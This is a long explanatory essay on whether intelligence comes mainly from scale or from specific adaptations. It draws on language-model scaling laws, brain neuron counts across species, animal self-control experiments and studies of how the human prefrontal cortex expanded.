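# Does intelligence depend mainly on scale or on specific adaptations?

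## What does it mean to ask whether intelligence comes from scale?

Psychologists, biologists and AI researchers all ask where intelligence comes from. One answer is that a mind becomes more capable mainly by having more neurons (or, in an AI system, more parameters) and more to learn from. Another is that some abilities require particular changes in how a mind is structured or how it learns, however large it is. The debate began over human evolution and now also matters for AI, because developers have made their systems larger year after year and want to know which abilities this will and won't produce.

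*Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (Laland and Seed, 2021), a review of what separates human minds from animal ones, reports that human brains have about three times the volume of chimpanzee brains and about three times as many neurons. Chimpanzees are capable animals that use about 20 types of tool, sometimes as many as five to reach a single goal, but humans run central banks and build particle accelerators. A threefold difference in brain volume and neuron count looks too small to explain that gap in ability.

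Whether a threefold difference in brain size is too small to explain the gap between chimpanzees and humans depends on how ability grows with size, which we can't tell from the factor of three alone. If ability rises in proportion to size, something besides size must have changed, but if it rises steeply past some threshold, tripling could be enough. The comparison also sets the brain size of one individual against achievements like the particle accelerator, which is the work of thousands of people using physics that took centuries to collect. A fairer test would compare one chimpanzee with one human who had never learned anything from anyone, but no ethical experiment could produce such a human.

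### Scale and adaptation

Scale means the quantity of a learning system's resources. In a brain these are neurons, synapses (the connections between neurons) and learning time. In an AI model they are parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), data, and compute (the amount of arithmetic that training takes). An adaptation is a specific change in how a mind is built or trained that adds an ability that more of the same resources would not.

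Doubling the neurons in an ape's brain, while keeping the same cell types, pattern of wiring and rule for strengthening synapses, would be a change in scale. An adaptation would leave the number of neurons the same but add, for example, a circuit that holds one piece of information steady while the rest of the brain works on another. It could also change the learning rule, so that watching somebody else succeed strengthens a synapse as much as succeeding oneself. These changes count as adaptations only if the doubled brain would not have come to do the same thing anyway, and most of the dispute is about that condition. The two camps can agree about what humans do and still disagree about whether a larger ape brain would have come to do it too.

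Biologists use "adaptation" more broadly, for any trait that natural selection has shaped, and in that sense a bigger brain is itself an adaptation. Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, credit nearly everything distinctive about human thought to greater capacity, and they call the enlargement a "global adaptation". Both camps can therefore accept that human intelligence is an adaptation in the biologist's sense and still disagree about whether it depends mainly on scale. Only the narrower sense can be contrasted with scale.

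### The scaling law

For language models, researchers can put numbers on what scale buys. Such a model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and its loss measures how bad those predictions are on average. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), fitted equations that link loss to parameters, data and compute. The form in common use today comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

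L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which stays above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, since even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of the ideal. B/D^b is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens. A and B set how large these two added losses are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

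Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to data reconstructed from a figure in the original paper, and their constants matched those data better than the published ones. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that their own fitting procedure had stopped too early. The refitted values are 1.82 for E, 482 for A, 2,085 for B, 0.348 for a and 0.366 for b. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model, the size penalty is 0.081 and the data penalty is 0.075, giving a predicted loss of 1.97. Tripling only the parameters lowers the predicted loss from 1.97 to 1.95. Increasing both parameters and data tenfold instead, which takes about a hundred times the compute, lowers it to 1.89 and closes a little over half of the gap between Chinchilla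 and the floor.

These constants describe one family of language models, so we can't draw conclusions about chimpanzees from them. The form of the equation is still useful because it includes scale twice, as parameters (N) and as training data (D). Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so on a fixed budget a model with more parameters must train on less data. A model four times as large as Chinchilla with a quarter of the data would use the same compute, and the formula predicts a slightly worse loss for it, 1.99. The N that minimises L on a fixed budget grows as compute to the power b/(a+b), which is 0.51 with the refitted values. Parameters and data should therefore grow at nearly the same rate, and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers now deliberately train well past that ratio because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a small model with a great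 deal of training is cheap to run. By analogy, an ape whose brain tripled in size but whose childhood stayed the same length would have gained on only one of the two terms, so the definition of scale should include learning time.

The formula is quite reliable within the range of existing models but much weaker far outside it. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found three ways to count the parameters of the original models. The counts differed by as much as 15.2%, but the ratio stayed close to 20 under all of them. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute, the curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute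 needed to reach a given loss. Part of that spread came from imperfect fitting, but on artificial data two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 74.6.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that loss is also an imperfect proxy for performance on tasks. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, trained with the same compute on about a quarter of the data. The formula predicts a difference in loss of only about 0.02 between two such models. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, but Chinchilla did worse in four of the subjects. We can't predict from a smooth loss curve alone which abilities a larger model will gain, or when.

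The scaling law has another limit, which concerns adaptations directly. Adding parameters or data moves a model along the curve, while a better design changes the curve, say by lowering A. But halving A has the same effect on loss as multiplying the parameters by about seven, so within the formula every improvement in design just reduces the scale needed to reach a given loss. The equation cannot represent an ability that no amount of extra scale would have produced. The scaling law can show how much a bigger model improves at prediction, but it cannot by itself show that prediction was all the model needed.

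### Enlargement always brings some redesign

Real cases don't separate scale from adaptation as cleanly as the discussion so far has. Suppose a brain triples its neurons and each neuron keeps the same number of connections. Each neuron then connects to a third as large a share of the brain as before. Restoring the old share would take nine times as many connections as the original brain had, and the added wiring would need room. Signals would also arrive later because they would have farther to travel. *Evolution of the human brain*, a review of how primate brains grew, makes the general point that architecture and signal-processing time limit what a neural structure can do. A brain that only got bigger, without being rearranged, might well work worse.

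AI models also need adjusting, though less dramatically. Gopher's peak learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the parameters, was less than half of Chinchilla's, and the two models also differed in batch size, the amount of text used in each step. Developers also usually train a larger network from scratch rather than expanding a smaller one.

Defenders of scale can reasonably reply that much of this just keeps a larger system working. A website that grows from a thousand visitors to a million needs new servers and new ways to share the load, but it is still the same website. If all the differences between a chimpanzee's brain and a human's were of that kind, "a scaled-up chimpanzee brain" would be a fair description of the human one. In principle, we could test whether a change is of that kind by making it in a small system and seeing whether the system gains an ability.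 A lower learning rate would give a small model no new ability, but a circuit for holding information might.

However, nobody can run that test on the brains of human ancestors, and one change can do both jobs. For example, extra wiring at the front of the brain could keep a larger brain connected and also improve its control over attention. The changes needed for upkeep can also be hard to evolve, because evolution works through small steps, each of which has to leave a living animal. Other apes' brains may have stayed small because they lacked a rearrangement that an engineer would find trivial. In that case, "scale did it" and "a redesign did it" would describe the same event. The distinction still holds in clear cases, but in many cases between them the answer is "some of both".

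### Where a person's abilities come from

A person doing long division uses working memory (the small store that holds items during a task), which depends on inherited brain structure. She also uses her years of practice and a notation that other people invented long before she was born. She needs all three to do the division. People arguing about human intelligence often credit the whole performance to whichever source they study.

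Research on tools partly separates what children can work out alone from what they learn from others. Laland and Seed report that two-year-olds quickly learn to use a tool by watching someone else. When children have to make a tool on their own, for instance by bending a wire into a hook, they do no better than other flexible tool-using species until they are eight or nine, and a crow has solved the same problem. These results suggest that much of children's early advantage comes from picking up what others already know, though the readiness to do so may itself be inherited.

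The archaeological record helps separate inheritance from culture over a much longer span. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* analysed sequences of signs left by the first modern human hunter-gatherers in Central Europe. These sequences could encode about as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, the accounting signs of ancient Mesopotamia, though clearly less than later protocuneiform or true writing. The measure doesn't show what the signs meant. But if humans already had the capacity for such a system tens of thousands of years before protocuneiform, an increase in inherited capacity is a poor explanation for the later development of writing.

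The distinction is also unclear for language models. D in the scaling law is the number of training tokens, and people wrote most of that text, so increasing D also gives a model more of what human culture has accumulated. A result attributed to scale in AI may therefore be partly due to culture.

### How different, how important, and what follows for AI

Asking whether intelligence comes from scale combines three questions, and answering one does not by itself answer the others. How different are human brains from other animals' brains? How much does that difference matter for what people can do? How much does architecture (the layout of a network and its learning rule) matter for AI?

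Suppose, for illustration, that one small genetic change gave humans the capacity for grammar, and that science, law and everything else followed from language. Human brains would then differ only slightly from ape brains, but the difference would matter enormously. An AI developer could conclude that architecture is decisive, since one change to it transformed a species. The developer could also conclude that hardly anything remains to be invented, since one change was enough. Or the change might be irrelevant to AI, since language models learn grammar from text with a general learning rule and no special circuit for it. All of these conclusions fit the same facts about brains, so the developer needs evidence about AI systems to choose among them.

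Counting differences also does not show which of them made people more intelligent. Laland and Seed describe hundreds of human genes that show signs of recent selection and major changes in their activity in the brain. But some of those genes serve energy production, and a large brain needs a lot of energy, so some of the changes may have helped to power it.

### The main positions

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that capacity is enough, and that humans think differently because their minds can store more information per unit of time and pass more of it between their parts. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich takes a cultural view in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), arguing that human brilliance comes from sharing information across communities and generations. A third view is that people needed particular control abilities, and that the decisive gains were in functions such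 as working memory, attention control and the monitoring of one's own thinking. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review of the region behind the forehead, lends this some support. It links human achievements to a more developed working memory and more abstract processing, but also finds a continuum with other primates.

These positions overlap more than the disputes between their defenders suggest. Culture needs brains that can absorb it, and better working memory might just be an effect of extra capacity. Laland and Seed conclude that no single trait explains human performance and that many strong abilities reinforce one another. The positions differ on what would happen if one ingredient were missing. If capacity is enough, a large enough learner with ordinary experience should develop the control abilities without special provision for them. Otherwise, some learners, animal or artificial, should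 keep growing and still lack them.

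## Do animals with more neurons think better?

An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, and a fin whale's about five times as much, yet neither animal shows any sign of being smarter than us. People who attribute intelligence to scale argue that neuron count is a better measure of scale than weight. Neurons do the processing, and a gram of one animal's brain can hold many times more of them than a gram of another's.

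For a long time nobody had the counts to test that reply. Textbooks gave the human brain 100 billion neurons and 10 to 50 times as many glial cells, which support the neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel wrote in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) that she could find no reference for either figure. Her group counted 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells.

### Counting by making soup

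The older method, stereology, estimates a total from thin slices of brain. A researcher counts the cells inside small frames placed on a few slices and multiplies up to the whole volume. This works well if the frames are numerous and well placed, but neurons are packed much more densely in some parts of a brain than in others. The isotropic fractionator, which Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005, gets round the unevenness by destroying it:

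1. A researcher dissects the preserved brain into its main structures and cuts these into pieces small enough to grind.
2. She grinds each piece in a glass tube with a detergent that breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole.
3. She adds a dye that makes DNA glow, measures the volume of the liquid and shakes it until the nuclei are spread evenly.
4. She counts the glowing nuclei in at least four tiny samples and multiplies up to the full volume. This gives the number of cells.
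5. She adds an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons but not of other cells, and finds what share of the nuclei carry it. The number of cells times that share gives the number of neurons.

Suppose a piece of brain makes 50 millilitres of soup, and a sample of 100 nanolitres contains 100 nuclei. That is a million nuclei per millilitre, so the piece had 50 million cells. If 5% of the nuclei carry NeuN, the piece had 2.5 million neurons.

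*Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* (2025) states that the method assumes no cells are lost and every cell has exactly one nucleus. The method also misses some neurons, because most but not all types carry NeuN (*Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, 2014). *Cell and neuron densities in the primary motor cortex of primates* reports excellent agreement with the flow fractionator, but that method also starts with ground-up tissue, so it would share any loss of cells during grinding. Agreement with carefully sampled stereology, which other groups have also reported, is better evidence.

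### Why primates get more neurons per gram

Herculano-Houzel used neuron counts from some 30 species to compare how brain mass grows with the number of neurons. Within each group of animals, mass is roughly proportional to N^a, where N is the number of neurons and a is about 1.5 for rodents and about 1 for primates. A rodent brain with ten times the neurons is therefore about 35 times heavier, while a primate brain is only 10 or 11 times heavier. This is because neurons get larger as rodent brains gain more of them, so each gram holds fewer, whereas primate neurons stay much the same size.

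If rodent brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.5, a rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain would weigh about 29 kg. According to Herculano-Houzel, a rodent brain of 1.5 kg, about the weight of a human one, would hold 12 billion neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, or 7.2 times as many, and 7.2 to the power 1.5 is about 19, so the rodent brain would weigh about 19 times as much. The estimate rises to 31 kg with an exponent that gives exactly a 35-fold increase in mass for ten times the neurons.

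No such brain could exist, and the exact figure is unreliable. The largest living rodent, the capybara, has a brain of under 100 grams, so the calculation extrapolates the rule about 400-fold beyond the data. The figure also depends heavily on the exponent. A newer fit across many non-primate mammals gives an exponent of about 1.29, which would put the brain's weight between 6 and 8 kg. The comparison with primates holds with either exponent, because a non-primate would still need a brain at least four times as heavy as ours.

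The rule matters for human evolution because, on these counts, the human brain has about as many neurons as the rule predicts for a primate brain of its weight. Herculano-Houzel therefore calls it a scaled-up primate brain. The fit is looser for individual parts of the brain. One equation for primates predicts 24.5 billion neurons in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, but the count is 16.3 billion.

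Dense packing of neurons is an adaptation in the biologist's sense, but it looks more like a way to reach a larger scale than a source of new abilities. Going from the chimpanzee's 28 billion neurons to the human 86 billion took a brain about three times as heavy. Under the rodent rule, the brain would have had to be more than five times as heavy, or about 2.4 kg. Dense packing doesn't reduce the energy the neurons use, which Herculano-Houzel puts at about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons whatever their size, or some 516 kilocalories a day for a human brain.

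### The counts

Birds pack neurons even more tightly than primates do. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues counted neurons in 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds have about twice as many as primates with brains of the same weight (*Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, 2016). A large share of these neurons are in the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex. The raven figures below come from this study, and the others come from studies by Herculano-Houzel, her collaborators and researchers using the same method.

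| Animal | Whole brain | Cortex (raven: pallium) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16.3 billion | Isotropic fractionator |
| Chimpanzee | about 28 billion | 6–7 billion | Isotropic fractionator for the cortex; whole brain predicted from the primate rule |
| African elephant | about 257 billion | 5.6 billion | Isotropic fractionator |
| Northern minke whale | 57.5 billion | 3.2 billion | Isotropic fractionator; stereology gives 12.8 billion for the cortex |
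| Rhesus macaque | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion | Isotropic fractionator |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion | Isotropic fractionator |

In the column for cortical neurons, humans come first and chimpanzees second, the order most people would expect for intelligence. But in the whole-brain column, elephants have three times as many neurons as humans, and a minke whale has twice as many as a chimpanzee.

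### The trouble with elephants

In the 2013 chapter, Herculano-Houzel predicted that the human brain would have more neurons than any other animal's, and suggested that this might explain human abilities. The elephant count, published a year later, showed that elephants have more neurons than humans. But almost 98% of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Most mammals have about four neurons there for each one in the cortex, while elephants have 45.

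Defenders of the neuron theory now count cortical neurons instead. Other researchers had proposed this measure in 2005, so it wasn't invented to explain elephants away. But the change is somewhat awkward, because the 2013 chapter took the steady four-to-one ratio of cerebellar to cortical neurons as a sign that the cerebellum also contributes to thinking. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), including Herculano-Houzel, suggest a compromise in which cerebellar neurons up to the usual ratio help with cognition and the surplus handles sensing and movement, such as controlling a trunk. That is plausible for elephants, but a trunk can't explain why brown bears have a ratio of 37 to one.

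### The trouble with whales

The number of cortical neurons in whales is disputed. Published stereological estimates are 12.8 billion for the minke whale and over 37 billion for the pilot whale, more than twice the human number. Scaling rules from whales' hoofed relatives predict only about 3 billion for the pilot whale. If the higher figure is right, then either cortical neuron count does not track intelligence in any simple way, or pilot whales are far more intelligent than anyone has noticed.

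To settle this, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues ground up half a minke whale's brain, dividing the cortex alone into 148 blocks. Doubling their count for the cortex gave 3.2 billion neurons, a quarter of the earlier stereological estimate. They attribute the gap to undersampling. The earlier estimate was based on 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and a count of at most 215 neurons per brain, probably less than one per counting frame. Glial cells are far more common, so the same frames would have contained plenty of them, and the two methods do give roughly similar counts of glia.

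This explains why the old estimate was unreliable, but it is less clear why it was four times too high. Chance alone would put a count of 215 neurons off by about 7%. Uneven tissue adds more error, but the old total requires an average of about 11,300 neurons per milligram of grey matter, and even the densest block in the new study had only 4,510. To produce that average, the frames would have had to land mostly in the densest layers of the cortex. Mistaking about one in eleven glial cells for neurons would also produce the old total, though this is a calculation, not a finding.

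The new count has weaknesses too. It comes from one animal, and the main check on it is that it fits the trend for other hoofed mammals, which was measured with the same method. An older direct count in a fin whale gave 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram, between the two minke whale figures. The new count, the lower of the two, is still better supported because it used the whole hemisphere and because the fractionator has matched good stereology elsewhere. A properly sampled stereological count of the same species would be the most useful next step.

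Even if we knew exactly how many neurons whales have, we wouldn't know how well they think. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues place large whales between monkeys and great apes in expected ability, but they base this ranking on neuron counts, so it isn't evidence that animals with more neurons think better. They also point out that a minke whale's cortical neurons have fewer branches and fewer contact points than a giraffe's, and that all of the whale's cortical neurons contain a protein involved in producing heat, compared with about 35% in hoofed mammals. One theory is that whales evolved large brains to cope with cold water. If some of the tissue is there to produce heat, neither its weight nor its neurons should count fully toward estimates of intelligence.

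Counting synapses instead of neurons makes a simple scale theory even harder to defend. Herculano-Houzel cites limited evidence that synapse density is about the same across species, which would make the total roughly proportional to brain size. A minke whale's cortex has about twice the mass of ours, so it would have about twice as many synapses. Synapses are also the closest thing a brain has to the parameters of an AI model, since both change with learning. Anyone who thinks scale explains why humans think better than whales therefore has to explain why neurons are a better measure of scale than synapses.

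### Do the animals with more neurons do better on tests?

Few species have both a neuron count and a good set of test results, so most studies use brain volume instead. Volume is a fair substitute within primates, because it rises almost in proportion to neuron number.

For much of the 20th century, researchers preferred to correct brain size for body size. The encephalization quotient divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body size, on the theory that larger bodies need more brain to run them and only the excess is available for thinking. Humans score high, with brains about seven times as large as those of typical mammals our size. But capuchin monkeys have a higher quotient than gorillas, even though capuchins do worse on cognitive tests.

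In *Overall brain size, and not encephalization quotient, best predicts cognitive ability across non-human primates*, Deaner, Isler and colleagues (2007) found that absolute brain size predicted a cognitive ranking of primate groups better than brain size corrected for body size did. The ranking pooled many earlier laboratory experiments. Pooling helps because an animal may fail one test because of its eyesight or its hands, and such physical demands vary between tests. However, the experiments were not designed to be compared, and the animals in them had very different histories.

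In *The evolution of self-control*, MacLean, Hare and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on the same two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube through an open end. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to keep using the ends rather than reach straight for the food it can now see. Each animal had ten tries. In the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly finds food under one container, watches the experimenter move the food to another, and has to look in the new place. Each animal had one try.

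Absolute brain volume predicted the scores best and explained considerably more of the variation than volume corrected for body size. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, but social group size made little difference. The strength of the link between brain volume and performance depends on the task and the animals. For species other than primates, brain volume explained about half of the variation on the cylinder task (r² = 0.52) but had no detectable link to performance on the A-not-B task (p = 0.71).

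Individual species do not always fit the overall trend. Chimpanzees scored 100% on the cylinder task and rhesus macaques 80%, as the theory predicts. But capuchins scored about 96% and gorillas 94%, although a gorilla's brain is seven times as large. Grey wolves have larger brains than coyotes, but they scored 77% and coyotes 95%.

The chimpanzees' perfect score is a more serious limit for the question of human intelligence. A test on which chimpanzees already make no mistakes can't show what another tripling of the brain would add. The study's trend covers sparrows to apes, so we would have to extrapolate it to people.

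### Ravens with perfect scores

Only seven of the 36 species were birds. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues gave the cylinder task to three more bird species in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016). The five ravens never made a mistake, jackdaws averaged 97% correct and New Caledonian crows 92%. A chimpanzee's brain is about 25 times the size of a raven's, and a gorilla's is 94 times the size of a jackdaw's.

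Kabadayi and colleagues suggested that neuron counts might explain the result better than brain size, though nobody had yet published enough counts for birds. Counts published later that year only partly support this. The chimpanzee's brain is 25 times the size of the raven's but has only about five times as many cortical or pallial neurons, which is still a large difference for two animals with the same score. Macaques have more of these neurons than ravens and did clearly worse.

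Among birds, however, those with larger brains did better when Kabadayi and colleagues combined their three species with the earlier seven, and absolute brain size again predicted scores better than relative size. So scale may matter within a group of related animals, in addition to differences between groups that size doesn't capture. The task may also be too easy to separate good performers, whatever their brains are like.

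### What did the two tasks measure?

Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, objected that the tasks are not evidence about how self-control evolved. Self-control usually means giving up a small reward now for a better one later. Both tasks offer only one reward, and the animal has to hold back a movement that won't get it. On tests with a real delay, crows and parrots do about as well as primates, according to the review *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (2019), although differences in method make exact comparisons hard. The correlation with brain size still stands, but it applies to holding back a movement, not to waiting for a better reward.

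Experience can also be mistaken for ability. An animal that has never encountered a transparent surface may bump into the tube because it doesn't know that something invisible can be solid. Four of the seven bird species in the original study improved over their ten tries, which suggests that they were learning about the tube. Kabadayi's crows and ravens had been familiar with transparent objects since they were young. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (2017) examines whether parrots' failures are due to the birds or the task.

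The A-not-B task is an even weaker test. *Does absolute brain size really predict self-control* (Jelbert, Taylor and Gray, 2016) reports that New Caledonian crows trained to follow a human hand did significantly better on the task than untrained crows. Captive apes may well pick up a habit of watching hands from their keepers, but that habit has little to do with self-control. The original study also counted searching a third container, which never held food, as a failure of inhibition, even though the animals had no habit of looking there.

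*Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) reanalyzes these data and argues that only monkeys and apes can inhibit a tempting response, because they were the only group to beat chance on the A-not-B task. If so, this ability would be a specific adaptation rather than an effect of brain size. But the comparison includes only three bird species and one rodent species, and each animal had a single try, so those groups' failure to beat chance is weak evidence that they lack inhibition. The ravens' perfect scores on the cylinder task also count against the claim, unless that task doesn't measure inhibition. If it doesn't, the original evidence for an effect of brain size would lose the stronger of its two tasks.

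Body size is another possible confound, since larger animals might need more neurons just to sense and move. Larger bodies evidently don't need many more neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum, in the regions that link the brain to the rest of the body, because a minke whale weighing several tonnes has only about 88 million there. Within the cortex, though, much of the tissue handles sight, touch and movement, and the share varies between species. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues accept that the number of neurons in the associative areas, which combine information from several senses, is probably a better measure than the total, but counts for those areas are much rarer.

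### Do animals have a general intelligence?

So far, "thinking better" has meant doing well on whatever tests were available. In people there is a reason for treating different tests as measures of one thing, since those who do well on one tend to do well on the rest. Psychologists describe this with a general factor, g. In the simplest model, a person's score on test i is

x_i = λ_i × g + s_i

where λ_i is how strongly the test depends on g, and s_i covers abilities specific to that test, plus luck. If animals have nothing like g, asking which species is more intelligent may be like asking whether a swimmer is more athletic than a gymnast.

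Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik's review, *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), found support for a general factor of intelligence in rodents and primates, but the evidence from nonhuman animals is still limited and somewhat conflicting. *Waiting for a better possibility* (2022) cites a study in which chimpanzees with more self-control also did better on a set of other cognitive tests. Part of this correlation might come from temperament, though, since a calm animal that likes working for food will do better on nearly every test.

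Reader and colleagues (2011) counted published reports of tool use, social learning and similar behaviour in primates, and found that species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others. Their results also correlated at 0.7 with a ranking of species based on laboratory tests. It is therefore reasonable to call some primate species generally more capable than others. But these findings don't show that primates have a single general ability, because a larger brain might have more room for each of several separate abilities.

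### Birds and monkeys with equal numbers of neurons

If intelligence depends mainly on the number of neurons, two animals with the same number should be about equally intelligent even when their brains are built differently. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tested this by comparing birds and primates, whose last common ancestor lived over 300 million years ago. Most of the mammalian cortex has six layers with neurons arranged in columns, while the neurons in a bird's pallium are grouped in clusters.

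The study paired a squirrel monkey (3.2 billion neurons) with a blue-and-yellow macaw (3.1 billion), and an owl monkey (1.5 billion) with a grey parrot (1.6 billion). It collected reports of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild and, where possible, removed details that would identify them as birds or primates. Online workers then rated how cognitively complex the behaviour was, and the analysis included only the 77 who had understood the instructions.

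The raters scored the two animals with more neurons, the squirrel monkey and the macaw, higher overall than the other monkey and parrot, and did not consistently favour either birds or primates. Most of the lead came from tool use, where the squirrel monkey and the macaw were 0.1 points apart on a ten-point scale and both more than 3.5 points ahead of the other two. The monkeys scored higher than the parrots with similar neuron counts on finding their way and choosing shelter, while the parrots tended to score higher on social behaviour.

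This is weak evidence, as AI Impacts itself says. The raters were not experts, and there were only two animals of each brain size, so any other trait shared by the larger-brained pair could explain the result. The low tool-use scores are based on a lack of reports from the wild, but grey parrots do use tools in captivity. Matching the animals by whole-brain neuron counts is also a problem, because birds have a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain. The parrots therefore had more pallial neurons than the monkeys had cortical neurons. If those are the neurons that matter for intelligence, the parrots should have scored higher than the monkeys, but they did not.

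Still, intelligent behaviour probably doesn't need a six-layered cortex, since parrots and crows show it without one. Brains laid out quite differently can produce similar behaviour once they have enough neurons. Someone who favours adaptations can answer that birds and primates evolved the necessary circuits separately, and behavioural comparisons can't rule that out.

### How much can a neuron count tell us?

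The most direct challenge to inferring intelligence from neuron counts came from a dispute about dinosaurs. In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had as many forebrain neurons as a baboon, and suggested that it may have had comparable abilities. In *How smart was T. rex?*, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2024) disputed both the estimate and the inference. They argued that the estimate assumed too large a brain and too high a density of neurons, and that even a correct count would be a poor guide to behaviour without evidence about the animal's anatomy, relatives and way of life.

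Herculano-Houzel's side can argue that the number of neurons in the cortex or pallium is the best single anatomical predictor of cognitive ability across vertebrates. Even if that is true, individual predictions can be badly wrong, especially for an animal unlike those used to establish the correlation. The minke whale study similarly concedes that whale neurons may process less than the same number of primate neurons.

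Insects give further reason to doubt that animals with more neurons think better. A honeybee has about a million neurons, roughly a thousandth of what a raven has in its pallium alone. Yet Giurfa and colleagues showed in 2001 that honeybees can learn the rule "choose the one that matches what you just saw" and apply it to things they had not met in training. Bees that had learned the rule with smells could also use it with colours. Other experiments have found that bees learn from one another.

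A small circuit may be enough for any one of these tasks, and more neurons may let an animal do more of them or remember more. Chittka and Niven, in *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009), argue that much of the extra tissue in large brains repeats circuits that small brains already have, which gives finer senses and more storage but not necessarily new kinds of processing. If they are right, neuron counts are most informative for comparing brains that are wired alike. Whether chimpanzee and human brains are wired alike depends on what else changed as the human brain grew.

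## What changed in the human brain besides its size?

Herculano-Houzel calls the human brain a scaled-up primate brain mainly because its neuron count is about what the primate trend predicts. But a brain could match that trend and still divide its neurons differently among regions, connect them differently, or keep them learning for longer. Researchers have found all three kinds of difference, but it is harder to say which would have come with a larger brain anyway.

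Comparing proportions doesn't settle this, because proportions change with size. Biologists usually describe the change with a power law:

P = k × C^a

In the equation P = kC^a, P is the size of a region, C is the size of the whole cortex, and k and a are constants. If a is 1, the region takes up the same share of the cortex in every species. If a is above 1, its share grows with the cortex, so the primate with the largest cortex will have the largest share without any special change. A large region is therefore evidence of redesign only if it is clearly larger than expected from the trend in other primates.

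### The dispute over the prefrontal cortex

Most of the argument has been about the prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead. Gabi and colleagues, in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016), found that it holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. They concluded that the human prefrontal cortex stands out mainly for how many neurons it has in total, since its share of the cortex's neurons is ordinary.

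The result depends on where researchers draw the back edge of the prefrontal cortex. Gabi's group counted everything in front of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, as prefrontal. That boundary is easy to find in any primate. But Smaers, Gómez-Robles and colleagues (2017) objected in *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex in Great Apes and Humans* that the prefrontal cortex extends further back in humans than in chimpanzees, so the method misses more of it in humans.

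Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*, used brain scans of 60 humans, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaques to measure how much the choice of boundary affects the estimated size of the prefrontal cortex. When they used the corpus callosum as the boundary, the prefrontal cortex made up 15% of the cortex's grey matter (the tissue that holds the neurons' cell bodies) in humans and 14% in chimpanzees. When they based the boundary on the layering of the cells and other features of the tissue, the figures were 21% and 17%.

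| | Macaque | Chimpanzee | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical grey matter | 34 cm³ | 134 cm³ | 512 cm³ |
| Prefrontal share of grey matter (tissue boundary) | 13% | 17% | 21% |
| White matter | 22 cm³ | 119 cm³ | 443 cm³ |
| Prefrontal share of white matter (corpus callosum boundary) | 5% | 7% | 12% |

These figures allow a rough test of the scaled-up view, although Donahue and colleagues warn that three species are too few for a proper one. A power law drawn through the macaque and chimpanzee figures predicts that the prefrontal share of grey matter in a cortex of human size would be about 23%. The actual human share is 21%, which is no larger than scaling predicts. For white matter, the fibres that connect distant neurons, the same calculation predicts a prefrontal share of about 9%, but the human share is 12%.

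Smaers and colleagues studied more species and reached a stronger conclusion, that both great apes and humans have more prefrontal cortex than expected from the trend in other primates. Their results are clearest when they compare the prefrontal cortex with the primary visual cortex and the frontal motor areas. But the primary visual cortex is less than twice as large in humans as in chimpanzees, while the whole cortex is almost four times as large, so almost any other region will look enlarged compared with it. When they compared the prefrontal cortex with the rest of the cortex instead, the excess in grey matter was marginal in one dataset (p = 0.061) and clear in the other (p = 0.007). They date part of the expansion to the ancestors of all great apes, 15 to 19 million years ago. Chimpanzees inherited that part too, so it can't explain why humans differ from them.

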